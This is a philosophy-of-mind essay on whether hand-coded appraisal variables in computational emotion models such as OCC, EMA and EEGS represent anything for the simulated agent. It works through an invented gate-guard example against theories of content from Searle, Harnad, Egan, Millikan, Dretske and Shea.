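# Do hand-coded appraisal variables represent anything for the agent that has them?

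## Appraisal variables and what it means for one to represent something

An appraisal variable is a value that a computer program stores to rate an event, action or object against a simulated agent's goals, standards or tastes. The idea comes from appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories according to which people's emotions depend on how they evaluate a situation. *EEGS* (Ojha, Vitale and Williams, 2020) gives the example of a family with children who accidentally wander onto a nudist beach and feel embarrassed, whereas a young couple might laugh. Since the early 1990s, programmers have built the idea into game characters, social robots and virtual humans. A typical program stores a "desirability" for each event its character meets, derives joy from a positive value and distress from a negative one, and picks a matching facial expression or action.

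The name "desirability" suggests that the number is a judgement that the event is good or bad for what the character wants. It may be one in some thin sense, or the judgement may belong wholly to the programmer who picked the name, and the character may have only a number. Philosophers of mind have several theories of what makes an inner state about something, and these theories conflict over cases like this. The conflict matters for, among other things, higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious when its subject has a further mental state about it. Those theories therefore require a mental state at the lower level.

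### The OCC model

Many emotion programs take their variables from a single book, Ortony, Clore and Collins's *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). Its model, now called the OCC model after their initials, starts from what a person is reacting to, which can be an event, an action for which somebody is responsible, or an object. People judge events against their goals, so a promotion is good news to someone who wanted it. They judge actions against standards, meaning norms and values, which is why a lie can seem wrong even when it harms nobody. They judge objects against their tastes.

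Desirability rates an event by its effect on the agent's goals, positive where the event helps and negative where it hinders. Blameworthiness rates an action by how far it violates the agent's standards. Many programs store a single signed quantity, praiseworthiness, and treat a negative value as blame, so a praiseworthiness of −0.5 is a blameworthiness of 0.5. The corresponding variable for objects is usually called appealingness.

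Emotions follow from these ratings, singly or in combination. An undesirable event produces distress. A blameworthy action produces reproach if someone else did it and shame if the agent did. Anger requires an undesirable event caused by another person's blameworthy action. If a storm blows a gate open, a guard who wanted it shut has cause for distress but not anger, because no person opened it. If a passer-by rattles the gate but fails to open it, the guard may disapprove of him, but nothing undesirable has happened, so in OCC terms this is only reproach. Gratitude requires a desirable event caused by another person's praiseworthy action.

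All this describes emotions without describing a mechanism that produces them, as Ortony and colleagues intended. They present their task as specifying the psychological structure of emotions in terms of descriptions of situations. Twenty-five years after the first edition, Clore and Ortony (2013), in *Psychological Construction in the OCC Model of Emotion*, said more bluntly that appraisals are aspects of situations that distinguish one emotion from another, "rather than triggers that elicit emotions". Brosch, in *Comment*, likewise reads the model as one of the structural theories, which use appraisals to describe situations and make no claim that appraisals cause emotions.

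Logicians could restate the OCC definitions almost unchanged, but programmers had to specify what produces an emotion such as anger. In an OCC program, the stored rating produces it. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, explicitly assume that appraisal causes emotion, and they observe that most computational models are built on the same assumption. An OCC program therefore uses the book's vocabulary for a mechanism that Ortony, Clore and Collins did not propose. Even if they were right about human anger, that wouldn't settle whether a number in a program represents anything.

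### Typed values and computed values

*Computational Models of Emotion*, by Marsella, Gratch and Petta, divides an emotion program into two steps. Appraisal derivation computes the values of the appraisal variables from the agent's situation, and affect derivation computes an emotion from those values, typically with if-then rules. Some programs do only affect derivation, and a person appraises the situation and types in the values.

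*Visual Simplified Characters' Emotion Emulator Implementing OCC Model* (Laureano-Cruces, Hernández-Domínguez and colleagues, 2020) describes EVE, a program that emulates the feelings of characters in stories. The user names an event and enters its desirability on a scale from −5 to +5. Actions get a number on a scale of the same length, from highly censurable to praiseworthy. An event's desirability is the same for every character, which the developers admit is unrealistic, but they wanted to limit how many values users had to enter. Characters differ in how much they like one another. When Desdemona suffers a misfortune of −5 (her father opposes her marriage to Othello), the program combines that value with each onlooker's affection for her and looks up the resulting change in happiness in a matrix. Othello, who loves her, becomes sad, while Iago, who doesn't, becomes happy. The developers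 filled in the matrix from personal experience and their own interpretation of how people react. EVE never works out that the father's opposition is bad for Desdemona, because a person has already decided that.

In Gebhard's *ALMA*, an author writes appraisal rules for each character in a preparation phase, and the program applies them at runtime. Under such a rule, to use an example from Marsella and colleagues, Valerie would appraise an attack on her by Sven as undesirable. An author may not need to write much. In a table of appraisal tags from DFKI, the German research centre where Gebhard worked, the tags BadEvent and BadActOther together give negative desirability and negative praiseworthiness, on a scale from −1 to +1, and those in turn give anger.

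The same table appears to contain copying errors. It lists bad future events with positive desirability, so fear has the same variables as hope. It also gives anger the same variables as remorse, including "agency = self", although anger's tag describes someone else's bad act. A human reader can easily correct both entries because the tags and emotion names make the author's intent obvious, but a program that used only the listed variables could not tell hope from fear.

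The alternative is to write a rule that computes the value from the agent's goals and beliefs. EEGS, the Ethical Emotion Generation System, is a model for social robots and virtual agents, and its authors published their formulas in full. Its goals sit in a tree. Each goal concerns an action or an emotion, to which the system attaches a signed degree between −1 and +1. For goal $i$, let $d_{g_i}$ be that degree, $d_{e_i}$ the degree of the action that has just occurred, and $h_i$ the goal's distance from the root of the tree. When neither degree is zero, the "conduciveness" of the event to that goal is

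$$GC_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\big||d_{g_i}| - |d_{e_i}|\big|}{h_i} & \text{if the two degrees have the same sign} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\big||d_{g_i}| - |d_{e_i}|\big|}{h_i} - 1 & \text{if they have opposite signs} \end{cases}$$

and desirability is the average over all $N$ goals:

$$\text{desirability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} GC_i$$

Ojha and colleagues list action scores that include 0.31 for a greeting, 0.28 for starting a conversation, −0.17 for ignoring someone and −0.74 for a kick. For a goal of degree 0.31, two steps below the root, starting a conversation gives 1 − 0.03/2 = 0.985, which seems right. Ignoring someone gives 0.14/2 − 1 = −0.93, and a kick gives 0.43/2 − 1 = −0.785, so on the formula as printed, a kick is less bad for the goal than ignoring someone. This is one goal in an average over many, and a designer could presumably fix the formula. The number looks wrong if it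 is meant to assess the event, but if it is only the formula's output, there is nothing for it to be wrong about.

EEGS calculates blame more simply, by multiplying the degree of the action by the strength of the relevant standard. The sign depends on whether the standard favours or forbids the action. If a standard of strength 0.8 forbids kicking, a kick gets a blame value of −0.74 × 0.8 = −0.592.

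EMA derives desirability from a plan. The program represents the world as a set of propositions, assigns utilities to some of them, and records which actions bring about or block which states, with probabilities on future outcomes. A proposition is desirable if it has positive utility itself or makes a state with positive utility more likely. Marsella and Gratch work through 2.6 seconds of video in which a pigeon flies in at a window and an actor raises an umbrella against it. Injury is undesirable in itself, while having the umbrella is desirable only as a means of avoiding injury, so no programmer has to enter a value for umbrellas. EMA differs somewhat from OCC, though. After evaluation studies, Marsella and Gratch added the condition that anger requires the agent's control over the outcome not to be low. They also call the emotion labels "primarily a convenience", since the pattern of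 variables under the label selects the response.

Computed appraisal values can still depend on numbers that people supplied earlier. EMA computes appraisals from utilities, which have to be supplied. The action scores in EEGS come from a survey of people, and Ojha and colleagues use them in place of a first bodily reaction to the event, which their system doesn't produce. In some newer systems a learning process sets the appraisals, and EEGS itself starts with no standards and builds them up as it interacts with people. A rule makes an appraisal value depend on the rest of the agent's state. If the goals or the odds change, so does the desirability, whereas a typed value stays the same until somebody edits it.

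### The guard at the gate

Game characters are a natural place to test ideas about appraisal variables, because making characters believable is one of the main reasons people want emotion programs. In *Start Your EM(otion En)gine*, Smith (2023) built a development tool for this purpose. The guard in the following example is invented, and its simplified rules leave out mood, personality and the fading of emotions over time so that every number is visible.

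The guard's goal is to keep a gate closed, and the goal has a weight of 0.8. Before anything happens, the chance of success is 0.9. Then Tom opens the gate and the chance falls to 0.2. In the computed version of the guard, a rule multiplies the weight by the change in the chance of success:

$$\text{desirability} = 0.8 \times (0.2 - 0.9) = -0.56$$

The typed version has no such rule and stores neither the weight nor the chances. Its author imagined the scene, thought it fairly bad, and entered −0.6 next to "gate opened".

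Both versions contain a standard against opening the gate without permission, and breaching it gives a blameworthiness of 0.5. In both, if desirability is negative, anger is the mean of the magnitudes of desirability and blameworthiness, which is 0.53 in the computed version and 0.55 in the typed one. If anger exceeds 0.4, the guard challenges Tom. The rule requires negative desirability because the mean ignores signs, so a desirability of +0.6 would otherwise also produce an anger of 0.55. The mean is a crude theory of anger. Ojha and colleagues doubt that averaging simpler emotions gives an accurate intensity for a compound one, and they find no general agreement on what would.

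The two guards behave alike until their orders change. If the weight of the goal is lowered to 0.1, the computed desirability shrinks to −0.07, anger drops to 0.285, and the guard that computes desirability lets Tom pass. The guard with the typed entry keeps challenging people until its author changes that entry.

Now add two mistakes. In the *sensor error*, a faulty sensor reports that Tom has opened the gate, while the gate is in fact closed. Both versions run through exactly the steps above, and the guard challenges a man who has done nothing. In the *sign error*, the sensor works and Tom really does open the gate, but the author of the typed version has entered +0.6. Blameworthiness is still 0.5. Because desirability is positive, however, no anger arises. The guard is pleased, at least according to the program's label for the state, and lets Tom pass. Going by the DFKI table, a slip of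 this sort is not far-fetched. (The computed version has its own opportunity for one: a goal weight of −0.8 would give a desirability of +0.56.)

| Case | Gate in fact | Desirability | Blameworthiness | Anger | Guard's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error, computed | open | −0.56 | 0.5 | 0.53 | challenges Tom |
| No error, typed | open | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | challenges Tom |
| Sensor error, computed | closed | −0.56 | 0.5 | 0.53 | challenges Tom |
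| Sensor error, typed | closed | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | challenges Tom |
| Sign error, typed | open | +0.6 | 0.5 | none | lets Tom pass |

### Content, vehicle and misrepresentation

To say what, if anything, is mistaken in the guard in the last three rows, we need to distinguish a state's content from its vehicle. The content is what the state is about, or what it presents as being the case, so that the state can be correct or mistaken. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. In the guard, the vehicle is a stored number, and we can describe that number and its effects without deciding whether it has any content. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, separates two easily confused questions. The status question is what makes something a representation at all. Cognitive scientists will grant that status to some neural activity, for example, but not to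 the colour of a neuron. The content question is what a given representation is about.

Both questions are open for the guard's −0.56. If it does represent something, it might represent that the gate is open, that the opening is a setback for the guard's goal, or merely that the sensor has fired. It might also have imperative content, closer to an order to do something about Tom than to a report. Martínez notes that most theorists recognise imperative as well as informative content, and that one representation can have both.

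A theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state presents things as being some way they aren't. This rules out some simple theories, such as a toy account Martínez considers, which nobody has ever held, on which a state represents whatever causes it. An open gate causes the guard to store −0.56, but so does a faulty sensor beside a closed gate. On the toy account, the number therefore has the content "the gate is open or the sensor is faulty", which is true in both cases, so the sensor error no longer counts as an error. A theory needs a way to say that the state is supposed to go with the open gate and not the faulty sensor, and most of the serious disagreement between theories of content is about what makes this so.

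The guard's two errors also differ in where the fault lies. In the sign error, the information about the gate is right and the evaluation is wrong, if anything is. The sensor error is harder to place. If desirability rates the event *as reported*, then −0.56 is a good rating of a gate-opening and only the report is false. If it rates what has actually happened to the guard's goal, the rating is false too, because nothing has happened to the goal. The arithmetic is the same either way. The ambiguity is sharper in EMA, which currently assumes that the agent can fully observe the present state of the world, so a false report about that state would enter its appraisals as a certainty.

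Some content is derived, meaning that a thing has it only because somebody interprets the thing or assigns it a meaning. A red pin on a wall map can stand for a police station because the mapmaker said so, and it could have stood for a pub. Derived content is real, and it can be wrong, as when the pin is in the wrong street. But it is content for the map's users, not for the map. The −5 that a user of EVE enters for Desdemona's misfortune has at least this sort of content. The dispute is over whether the guard's number has any other sort.

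### Three readings of "for the agent itself"

Martínez gives an example close to this dispute. A tree's rings correlate with its age if the climate has been normal, so an onlooker can use them to work out the age. But nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent nothing to anything in the tree. He objects on similar grounds to theories that let scientists decide which conditions count as normal for a brain area. Such theories explain what the area's activity represents for the scientists, but they were meant to explain what it represents for the system that has it.

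However, people who argue about machine emotions do not always mean the same thing by "for the system that has it" or "for the agent itself".

Saying that a variable represents something for the agent can mean that its content does not depend on an interpreter. On this reading, the question is whether −0.56 would still be about the gate if the source code lost all its variable names and nobody ever looked at it again. Derived content fails this test by definition. Tree rings might pass, because their number correlates with the tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. They would pass if correlation under normal conditions were enough for content.

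It can mean that the agent uses the state, so that some process inside the agent takes the number as input and what the agent does depends on it. Both versions of the guard meet this condition in a modest way, because the anger rule takes desirability as input and the challenge depends on the outcome. The guard with the sign error still uses the +0.6, though with bad results. EVE uses its numbers less. They change a character's stored happiness and the face on the screen, but only the person watching acts on those changes.

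Or it can mean that a wrong value is a mistake by the agent's own norms. This is the most demanding reading. The guard's +0.6 is plainly a mistake by the norms of its author, who meant −0.6, and probably by those of a player who expected a challenge. It is much less clear that it is a mistake by any norm of the guard's. The guard does store a standard against opening the gate, but that is a rule for Tom's conduct, not for which numbers the guard ought to store. In the typed version, nothing conflicts with the +0.6. The computed version stores a goal and some odds that somebody could check a desirability against, but no process in the guard does so. Neither version rechecks the gate, so with a broken sensor either could keep challenging Tom over a gate that is shut.

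## The view that the variables are labels read by the designer

On one view, the guard makes no mistake in either case, because nothing in it is about the gate. It has only a number, which people read as a judgement because of its name. People who hold this view tend to conflate three complaints. They may mean that the programmer borrowed a psychological word without justifying it, that the number connects only to other symbols and never to gates or setbacks, or that content, in brains as well as programs, is something theorists attribute to a mechanism to make sense of it. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others, and they don't all lead to the same conclusion about −0.56.

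### Borrowed names

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked several bad habits of his fellow AI researchers, including the "wishful mnemonic". Ireson-Paine's summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, defines the term as a name for what you would like a program to do rather than what it does. McDermott's examples include UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He argues that someone who calls his program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott proposes calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *desystemize 5* reprints this passage by way of Melanie Mitchell.

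The guard's rule for desirability, treated in this way, becomes

$$G_1 = G_2 \times (G_3 - G_4)$$

With the names removed, a reader can still see that G₁ turns negative when G₃ falls below G₄, that G₂ scales the result, and that a negative value can help to trigger an action. By also watching the sensor and the guard, the reader can work out that G₁ turns negative when somebody opens the gate. In the typed version, the reader finds only a constant, −0.6, next to an event code. The constant still feeds the same anger rule, but the reader can no longer see a reason to prefer −0.6 to +0.6. The errors in the DFKI table would become just as hard to see without the names.

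So renaming is a useful check, and the computed guard holds up better under it than the typed one. But it can't show that a state has no content. The program runs the same way under either name, which shows only that the name doesn't affect how the program runs. Brain cells don't depend on names either. Neuroscientists say that a cell in the visual cortex represents edges because of what makes it fire and what its firing leads to, not because it is labelled "edge". If a neural state can have content without a name, then removing the name from −0.56 doesn't settle whether that value has content.

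GOAL is an awkward example for OCC programs because a programmer who defends the word "desirability" by pointing to the guard's goal must then defend the word "goal". The program itself contains a weight of 0.8 attached to the gate being closed.

Scheutz (2002), in *Agents with or without Emotions?*, applied McDermott's complaint to emotional agents. He quotes a paper by the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, "The robot has several emotion processes", as typical of the field. Authors who write like this, he says, leave five things unexplained:

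- what kind of state they are talking about
- why it bears the label it does
- how it differs from other states with the same label
- how they implemented it
- why that implementation really does implement that kind of state.

The guard's author can easily explain how the anger is implemented, since it is the mean of two magnitudes, and can also say that the state is a stored intensity. Nobody has explained why this mean should count as anger, or how it differs from a person's anger.

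One of Scheutz's examples is Em, a model that Scott Reilly and Joseph Bates based on OCC and used for a simulated cat called Lyotard. They changed the theory wherever a change seemed useful or necessary. In his dissertation, Reilly reviewed psychological work on emotion and allowed that it might be sound, but set it aside to give artists more direct control over their characters. This seems a reasonable way to make a convincing cat. Scheutz objects that Reilly went on to treat the characters as having emotions, even though a character can look emotional without having any.

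Scheutz's other argument is that most designers take a high-level causal description of emotion and implement it more or less directly. If the theory is that disappointment leads to sadness, a programmer can write a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them, in which a state called "disappointed" leads to one called "sad". The automaton reproduces the pattern in the theory but leaves out the many lower-level processes that produce it in a person. Those processes also determine what would have happened in slightly different circumstances, for instance if the person had half expected the bad news. Scheutz concludes that the automaton's states bear no resemblance to the human states with the same names.

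The typed guard is close to such an automaton. The computed guard has a little of what the typed guard lacks, because its anger depends on the weight of the goal and on the odds. Human anger depends on much more, and Scheutz gives no rule for how much of this a program would need to reproduce.

But Scheutz is criticizing emotion labels and doesn't offer a theory of content. He could be right about "anger" even if −0.56 represented a setback to the guard's goal. "Desirability" requires less than "anger" does. It requires a state that rates events against goals, but it doesn't obviously require anything like a human body or emotional life.

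Nor does Scheutz think that a program could never earn such labels. He holds that mental concepts presuppose a kind of architecture. A system without memory can't forget anything, and only a system that can consider future outcomes, assess how likely or desirable they are, and compare them with what actually happens can be disappointed. His proposal is to define an emotion by its functional role relative to a class of architectures. A system then has the emotion if and only if its architecture belongs to that class. The computed guard has crude versions of some of the parts that disappointment needs: an earlier chance of success, a later one and a weight. Whether those are enough would take an argument, but on his account there could be one. (Having *feelings* takes more, he says, because the agent must also represent parts of itself and monitor those representations. The guard does neither.)

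Wehrle (1998) had raised a related question a few years earlier in the subtitle of *Motivations Behind Modeling Emotional Agents*, "Whose Emotion Does Your Robot Have?" He doesn't answer it in the abstract, where he remarks that emotion, like intelligence, is hard to define, and wonders whether this is because the phenomena are varied or because of a "categorical misconception". The answer is clear for EVE, where the user makes the judgement, but less obvious for EMA, which derives desirability from a plan.

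### Ungrounded symbols

The complaint about grounding would remain even if every variable were accurately named. Its best-known source is the Chinese room, a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and he uses rules written in English to choose which characters to pass back. The rules identify characters only by their shapes. He doesn't know that one sheet is a story, another is a list of questions about it, and the characters he passes back are answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

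He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, yet he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, which is to match shapes and follow rules. If running the program were enough to understand Chinese, he would now understand it. Searle concludes that it isn't enough. His general reason is that rules about the shapes of symbols don't determine what the symbols mean.

We can put the guard's program into such a room. A slip arrives with a mark on it. The clerk, who doesn't know that there is a gate, looks up the mark, subtracts, multiplies, averages, and passes out another slip, and the guard challenges Tom.

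One reply to Searle is that the clerk is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand what the clerk doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Another reply is to put the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the camera would only send more characters into the room, and he wouldn't know they came from a camera. He would presumably say the same about the guard's sensor.

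The argument is persuasive about understanding for something as simple as the guard, but weaker about content. A cell in the early visual system may represent an edge even though neither the cell nor its neighbours understand what an edge is. So the clerk's ignorance is poor evidence that the slip doesn't represent the gate. Searle held that brains have causal powers that produce meaning, and that running a program isn't enough to have those powers. If so, those powers separate the cell from the slip, and somebody would have to explain what they are.

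Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, put the problem more constructively in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who already spoke another language might work out the meanings, as a codebreaker would, but someone with no language at all would go from one string of characters to another without ever reaching a meaning. An outsider can interpret the symbols only by supplying the meanings.

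Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to things without using further symbols. A system must be able to pick out members of a category from its sensory input, and an elementary symbol then names that category. Other symbols can get their meaning from combinations of elementary ones. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes" before seeing one.

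The guard's program defines anger by desirability and blameworthiness, and desirability by a goal weight and some probabilities. These definitions end in numbers that the designer typed. In EVE, the definitions reach such numbers immediately. In EEGS, they end in action scores from a survey, so they rest on something like real reactions, but those reactions belong to the people who answered the survey.

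Unlike the learner with the dictionary, the guard has a sensor, which causally connects its symbol for "gate open" to gates. This falls well short of being able to tell gates from other things, but it is a start on what Harnad wanted. The evaluation lacks even this connection. To build "setback" as one builds "zebra", the guard would need "gate open" and also something like "what I want". But nothing outside the program is connected to the weight of 0.8 as the gate is connected to the sensor's report, so the guard has no way to detect that an open gate is bad.

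Some researchers have looked for the missing connection in the body. *Grounding emotions in robots*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, links the problem to a robot's physical and homeostatic interaction with the world and asks whether a robot can have intrinsic emotions. Rolf Pfeifer had earlier argued for studying emotion in complete robots that must keep themselves going. If such work succeeded, it would show that lack of grounding is a defect of particular programs, which a designer could repair. Even now, lack of grounding is a serious objection to treating the typed −0.6 as a representation, and a somewhat less serious one for the factual part of the computed −0.56.

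### Content as a theorist's gloss

On the account that the philosopher Frances Egan defends in *How to Think about Mental Content*, grounding every symbol in the guard would still not give −0.56 its content independently of anyone's explanatory purposes. The account treats the states of a visual system the same way.

Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. One of her examples is a filter in the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of early vision, which takes in light intensities across the retinal image and calculates how they change from point to point. The theory describes the filter as computing a mathematical function. Its inputs represent the function's arguments and its outputs represent the values, and this is its *mathematical content*. The filter would compute the same function anywhere, even in an auditory system. Vision scientists also say that states in this process represent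 light or the edges of objects, which Egan calls *cognitive content*. They say this because they set out to explain how animals see, and at some point they have to show that the mathematics explains it. Cognitive content belongs to what Egan calls an "intentional gloss" on the theory, where "intentional" is the philosophical term for being about something.

She illustrates this with an imaginary mechanism, Visua, whose states correlate with the edges of objects. An exact duplicate exists on another planet, where light behaves differently and the same states correlate with shadows. Both mechanisms help their owners to see. Both perform the same computation, so that can't be what makes one represent edges and the other shadows. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows. This would be just as scientific, but less convenient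 for readers on either planet.

The guard's mathematical content is a multiplication, 0.8 × −0.7 = −0.56. Nothing in the function is specific to gates, and it could also calculate the 56-pence fall in expected winnings for someone whose chance of winning an 80-pence prize drops from 0.9 to 0.2. To explain what the guard does, we need the stored numbers, the rules that operate on them, and some facts about the surroundings, such as that the sensor usually fires when somebody opens the gate. Saying that the guard judges the opening to be a setback adds a convenient way of connecting these to what a player sees.

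The facts still limit what the number can be taken to represent. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, insists that assigning content requires empirical support. A theorist can't interpret a system's states as stock prices unless the states follow the market. She also takes the vehicles, the states that carry the content, to be real, with causal roles that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. But several contents may fit the facts. When a frog snaps at a fly, its visual state might represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing, and on Egan's view the choice depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Likewise, a programmer tracing a fault might take −0.56 to mean that the sensor has fired, while a player wondering why the guard is cross might take it to represent the setback.

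On this account, suggestive names can be legitimate. A theorist can use one, as Marr could with EDGE, to mark the role a structure should turn out to play before anyone has fully described the mechanism. The name is a wishful mnemonic if nobody ever replaces it with a description of the mechanism.

Egan allows that a state can misrepresent, but only relative to the capacity that a theorist is explaining. In the sensor error, the guard does its arithmetic correctly. If its task is to challenge people who open the gate, it has failed, and we can say that it misrepresented a closed gate as open. If its task is only to keep the gate shut, it has not failed, because the gate is shut. In the sign error, the +0.6 is wrong if the task is to stop intruders, but the designer of a comedy might have wanted a guard who is delighted by them. Only something like a hardware fault that gave −0.65 as the product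 of 0.8 and −0.7 would be a mistake in the mathematics. The guard's two errors are therefore mistakes only relative to a task that we have picked.

Egan's account applies to people as well as to artificial agents, which complicates the strong support it seems to give to the view that the variables are labels. She says that a mathematical characterisation covers biological and artificial computers alike, and most of her examples come from human cognitive science. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, extends the claim to everyday talk about what people think, on the ground that attributing content to a mental state *always* serves some practical purpose. Anyone who relies on her to show that −0.56 isn't really about the gate has to say much the same about a sentry's belief that the gate is open.

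A critic could try to keep the difference by denying that the guard has any cognitive capacity to explain. Egan's theory is about explanations of such capacities, and she says it has no implications for devices like the governor of a steam engine. But the critic would need a separate argument for classing the guard with the governor. In *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Chirimuuta suggests another way to keep the difference. She argues that we can be deflationary about the representations in scientists' models without being deflationary about the everyday notion of representation, which has its own place in how people give and ask for reasons. If so, the sentry's belief may keep its content even if the states in a model of his visual system have content only in a gloss. The guard gives no reasons, so its −0.56 would also have content only in a gloss.

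Egan's division between theory and gloss is also open to dispute. A reader of her summary objected that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it, so the theory was never free of interpretation. She replied that scientists do use content to describe what they want to explain, but this doesn't mean that their explanation uses content. Shagrir notes in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that her account depends on cognitive content not helping to determine which computation a system performs. If it does help, and cognitive content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. The guard's source code seems to settle which function the guard computes, although the designer wrote that code too.

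The disagreement most relevant to the guard is between the philosopher Nicholas Shea and Egan (2020), who criticises his theory in *Content is pragmatic*. Shea had anticipated objections like hers. He thinks that anyone who grants that inner states correlate with the world, that the system exploits those correlations, and that this explains its successes and failures has granted everything he needs, and is only arguing about the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is verbal, because she thinks the correlations explain the successes and failures and the word adds nothing essential. But neither disputes that the correlations are real. A critic who accepts the corresponding facts about the guard, and still says that it has only a label, needs to name something else that is missing. Egan's argument can't supply it, since whatever it rules out for the guard it also rules out for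 the brain.

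## The view that design gives the variables a representational function

A cell in the visual cortex that correlates with edges also has the function of detecting them, and many philosophers think this function is part of what makes it represent edges. The guard's author seems able to give a variable a function too, since people write code for a purpose. If the value −0.56 is there to register setbacks at the gate, perhaps it represents setbacks, and "desirability" is as justified a name as "smoke detector".

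### How a function makes error possible

Teleosemantics is the family of theories that ground content in function. A function can give us a reason, which the toy account of content lacked, to say that a state is supposed to go with one of its causes and not another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a small fox causes Joan to have a belief of a type that cats usually cause. If the state's function is to occur when a cat is there, the fox has triggered it when it wasn't supposed to occur, so Joan is wrong.

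This works only if a thing can keep a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin, but secreting melatonin is still its function. Teleosemanticists therefore distinguish a thing's function from what it currently does or can do, and most define it by the thing's history. On their account, a thing's function is roughly whatever earlier things of its type did that led natural selection to favour the type. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because only pumping helped our ancestors to survive.

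Artefacts have functions too, without natural selection. A trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designer meant it to be. Teleosemanticists usually set such functions aside, with good reason, because they want to explain how anything comes to be about anything, and a designer's intention is already about something. But someone who only wants to know whether the value −0.56 has any content at all needn't exclude them.

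### Where a hand-written number could get its function

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, holds that a new thing can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar, and the angle of the dance to the vertical matches the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) reports her point that the first dance ever made at exactly 42.5 degrees would still have the function of sending bees off at 42.5 degrees to the sun, because bees evolved to follow the general relation rather than a list of angles.

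The rule in the computed guard is a general relation of this sort. If the chance of keeping the gate closed fell from 0.9 to 0.37, the rule would store 0.8 × (0.37 − 0.9) = −0.424. If the rule has the function of rating setbacks, then −0.424 has the function of registering a setback of that size, even if nobody has ever thought of that value. The typed guard has no such rule, so its −0.6 can have only the function that the author gave that one entry.

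The rule's own function would have to come from its author, and how specific that function is depends on what the author had in mind. Shea makes a similar point about learning. An infant's mechanism for learning faces gives a newly learned response the specific function of tracking one particular person. Classical conditioning, which associates almost any stimulus with almost any other, gives a new association only the vague function of tracking something useful. If the author merely wanted a lively character, the guard's numbers would have only a vague function.

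Fred Dretske, another founder of the approach, was wary of functions that people assign. His example is a doorbell that rings because of a short circuit. The ring is supposed to indicate that somebody has pressed the button, but in this case it doesn't. It has that function only because people installed the doorbell for that purpose, and they could have given the ring another meaning if their purposes had been different. Dretske regarded such meaning as tainted by the intentions behind it, and he looked for functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

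It can be hard to say what something has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them draws them upward, and they die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, but not if they have the function of indicating the local magnetic north, which they still do correctly. Dretske thought both descriptions were plausible. The guard's sensor raises the same problem, because its signal could have the function of indicating an open gate or a closed circuit, and the sensor error counts as an error only on the first description. Design has an advantage over natural selection here, because the author can have had the gate in mind and not the circuit.

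Dretske eventually held that people could build an artefact that acquired content of its own by learning, but not one that had such content when it was built. The guard never learns anything, so on his view its numbers would have only the meaning that people give them.

Shea seems more generous. In a review, Dupre (2020), in *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, notes that intentional design can supply the norm in Shea's theory in place of the usual natural processes. The theory ties content to what Shea calls task functions. He illustrates them with a toy machine that moves along a line, compares its position with a target, T, and drives until the difference is zero. It gets to T from many starting points, and gets there even if something blocks it for a while or pushes it off course, so reaching T is a *robust* outcome. A robust outcome is a task function if it also meets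 at least one of these conditions:

- natural selection has favoured systems that produce it
- the system has learned from feedback to produce it
- it has helped the system, if the system is an organism, to stay alive
- somebody deliberately designed the system to produce it.

So Dupre is right about the definition. Shea includes design because people can build things that no feedback would sustain, such as a robot that finds its way to a power source from anywhere in the room and uses the energy to blow itself up. But he adds that what a system was designed to do depends on the designer's mental states, so design "does not form part of our account of where underived content comes from". He gives designed systems task functions because they resemble the natural cases in other ways, and then leaves them aside. On his account, the guard's number could have content, and that content could be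 false, but it would depend on the designer's mind.

The designer's intentions are also not enough, because the outcome has to be robust. In the typed guard, one signal leads to one constant and one response. This is close to the firing pin of a rifle, Shea's example of a case where appealing to representation explains nothing beyond what the chain of causes already explains. The computed guard could be somewhat more robust if its author connected it to more events, so that a stolen key, a broken hinge and an open gate all lowered the chance of success and led to the same challenge. Even then, it wouldn't keep correcting itself as the toy machine does. Shea thinks that robustness comes in degrees, and that content explains less where there is less robustness.

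### An assigned meaning and an assigned job

A programmer can give a number content more directly, by deciding what it means. A computer database, for example, may represent whatever its programmer intends. Shea distinguishes this from content that comes from a task function, and the difference matters for the guard.

An author can assign a variable a meaning by writing in the manual, "desirability: how good or bad this is for the guard", but could write the same about a number that no rule ever reads. Design can also give the variable a job. For example, the author might build a guard who stops people opening the gate, using a number that falls when the gate opens and triggers a challenge. What the number represents then depends on how the guard does that job.

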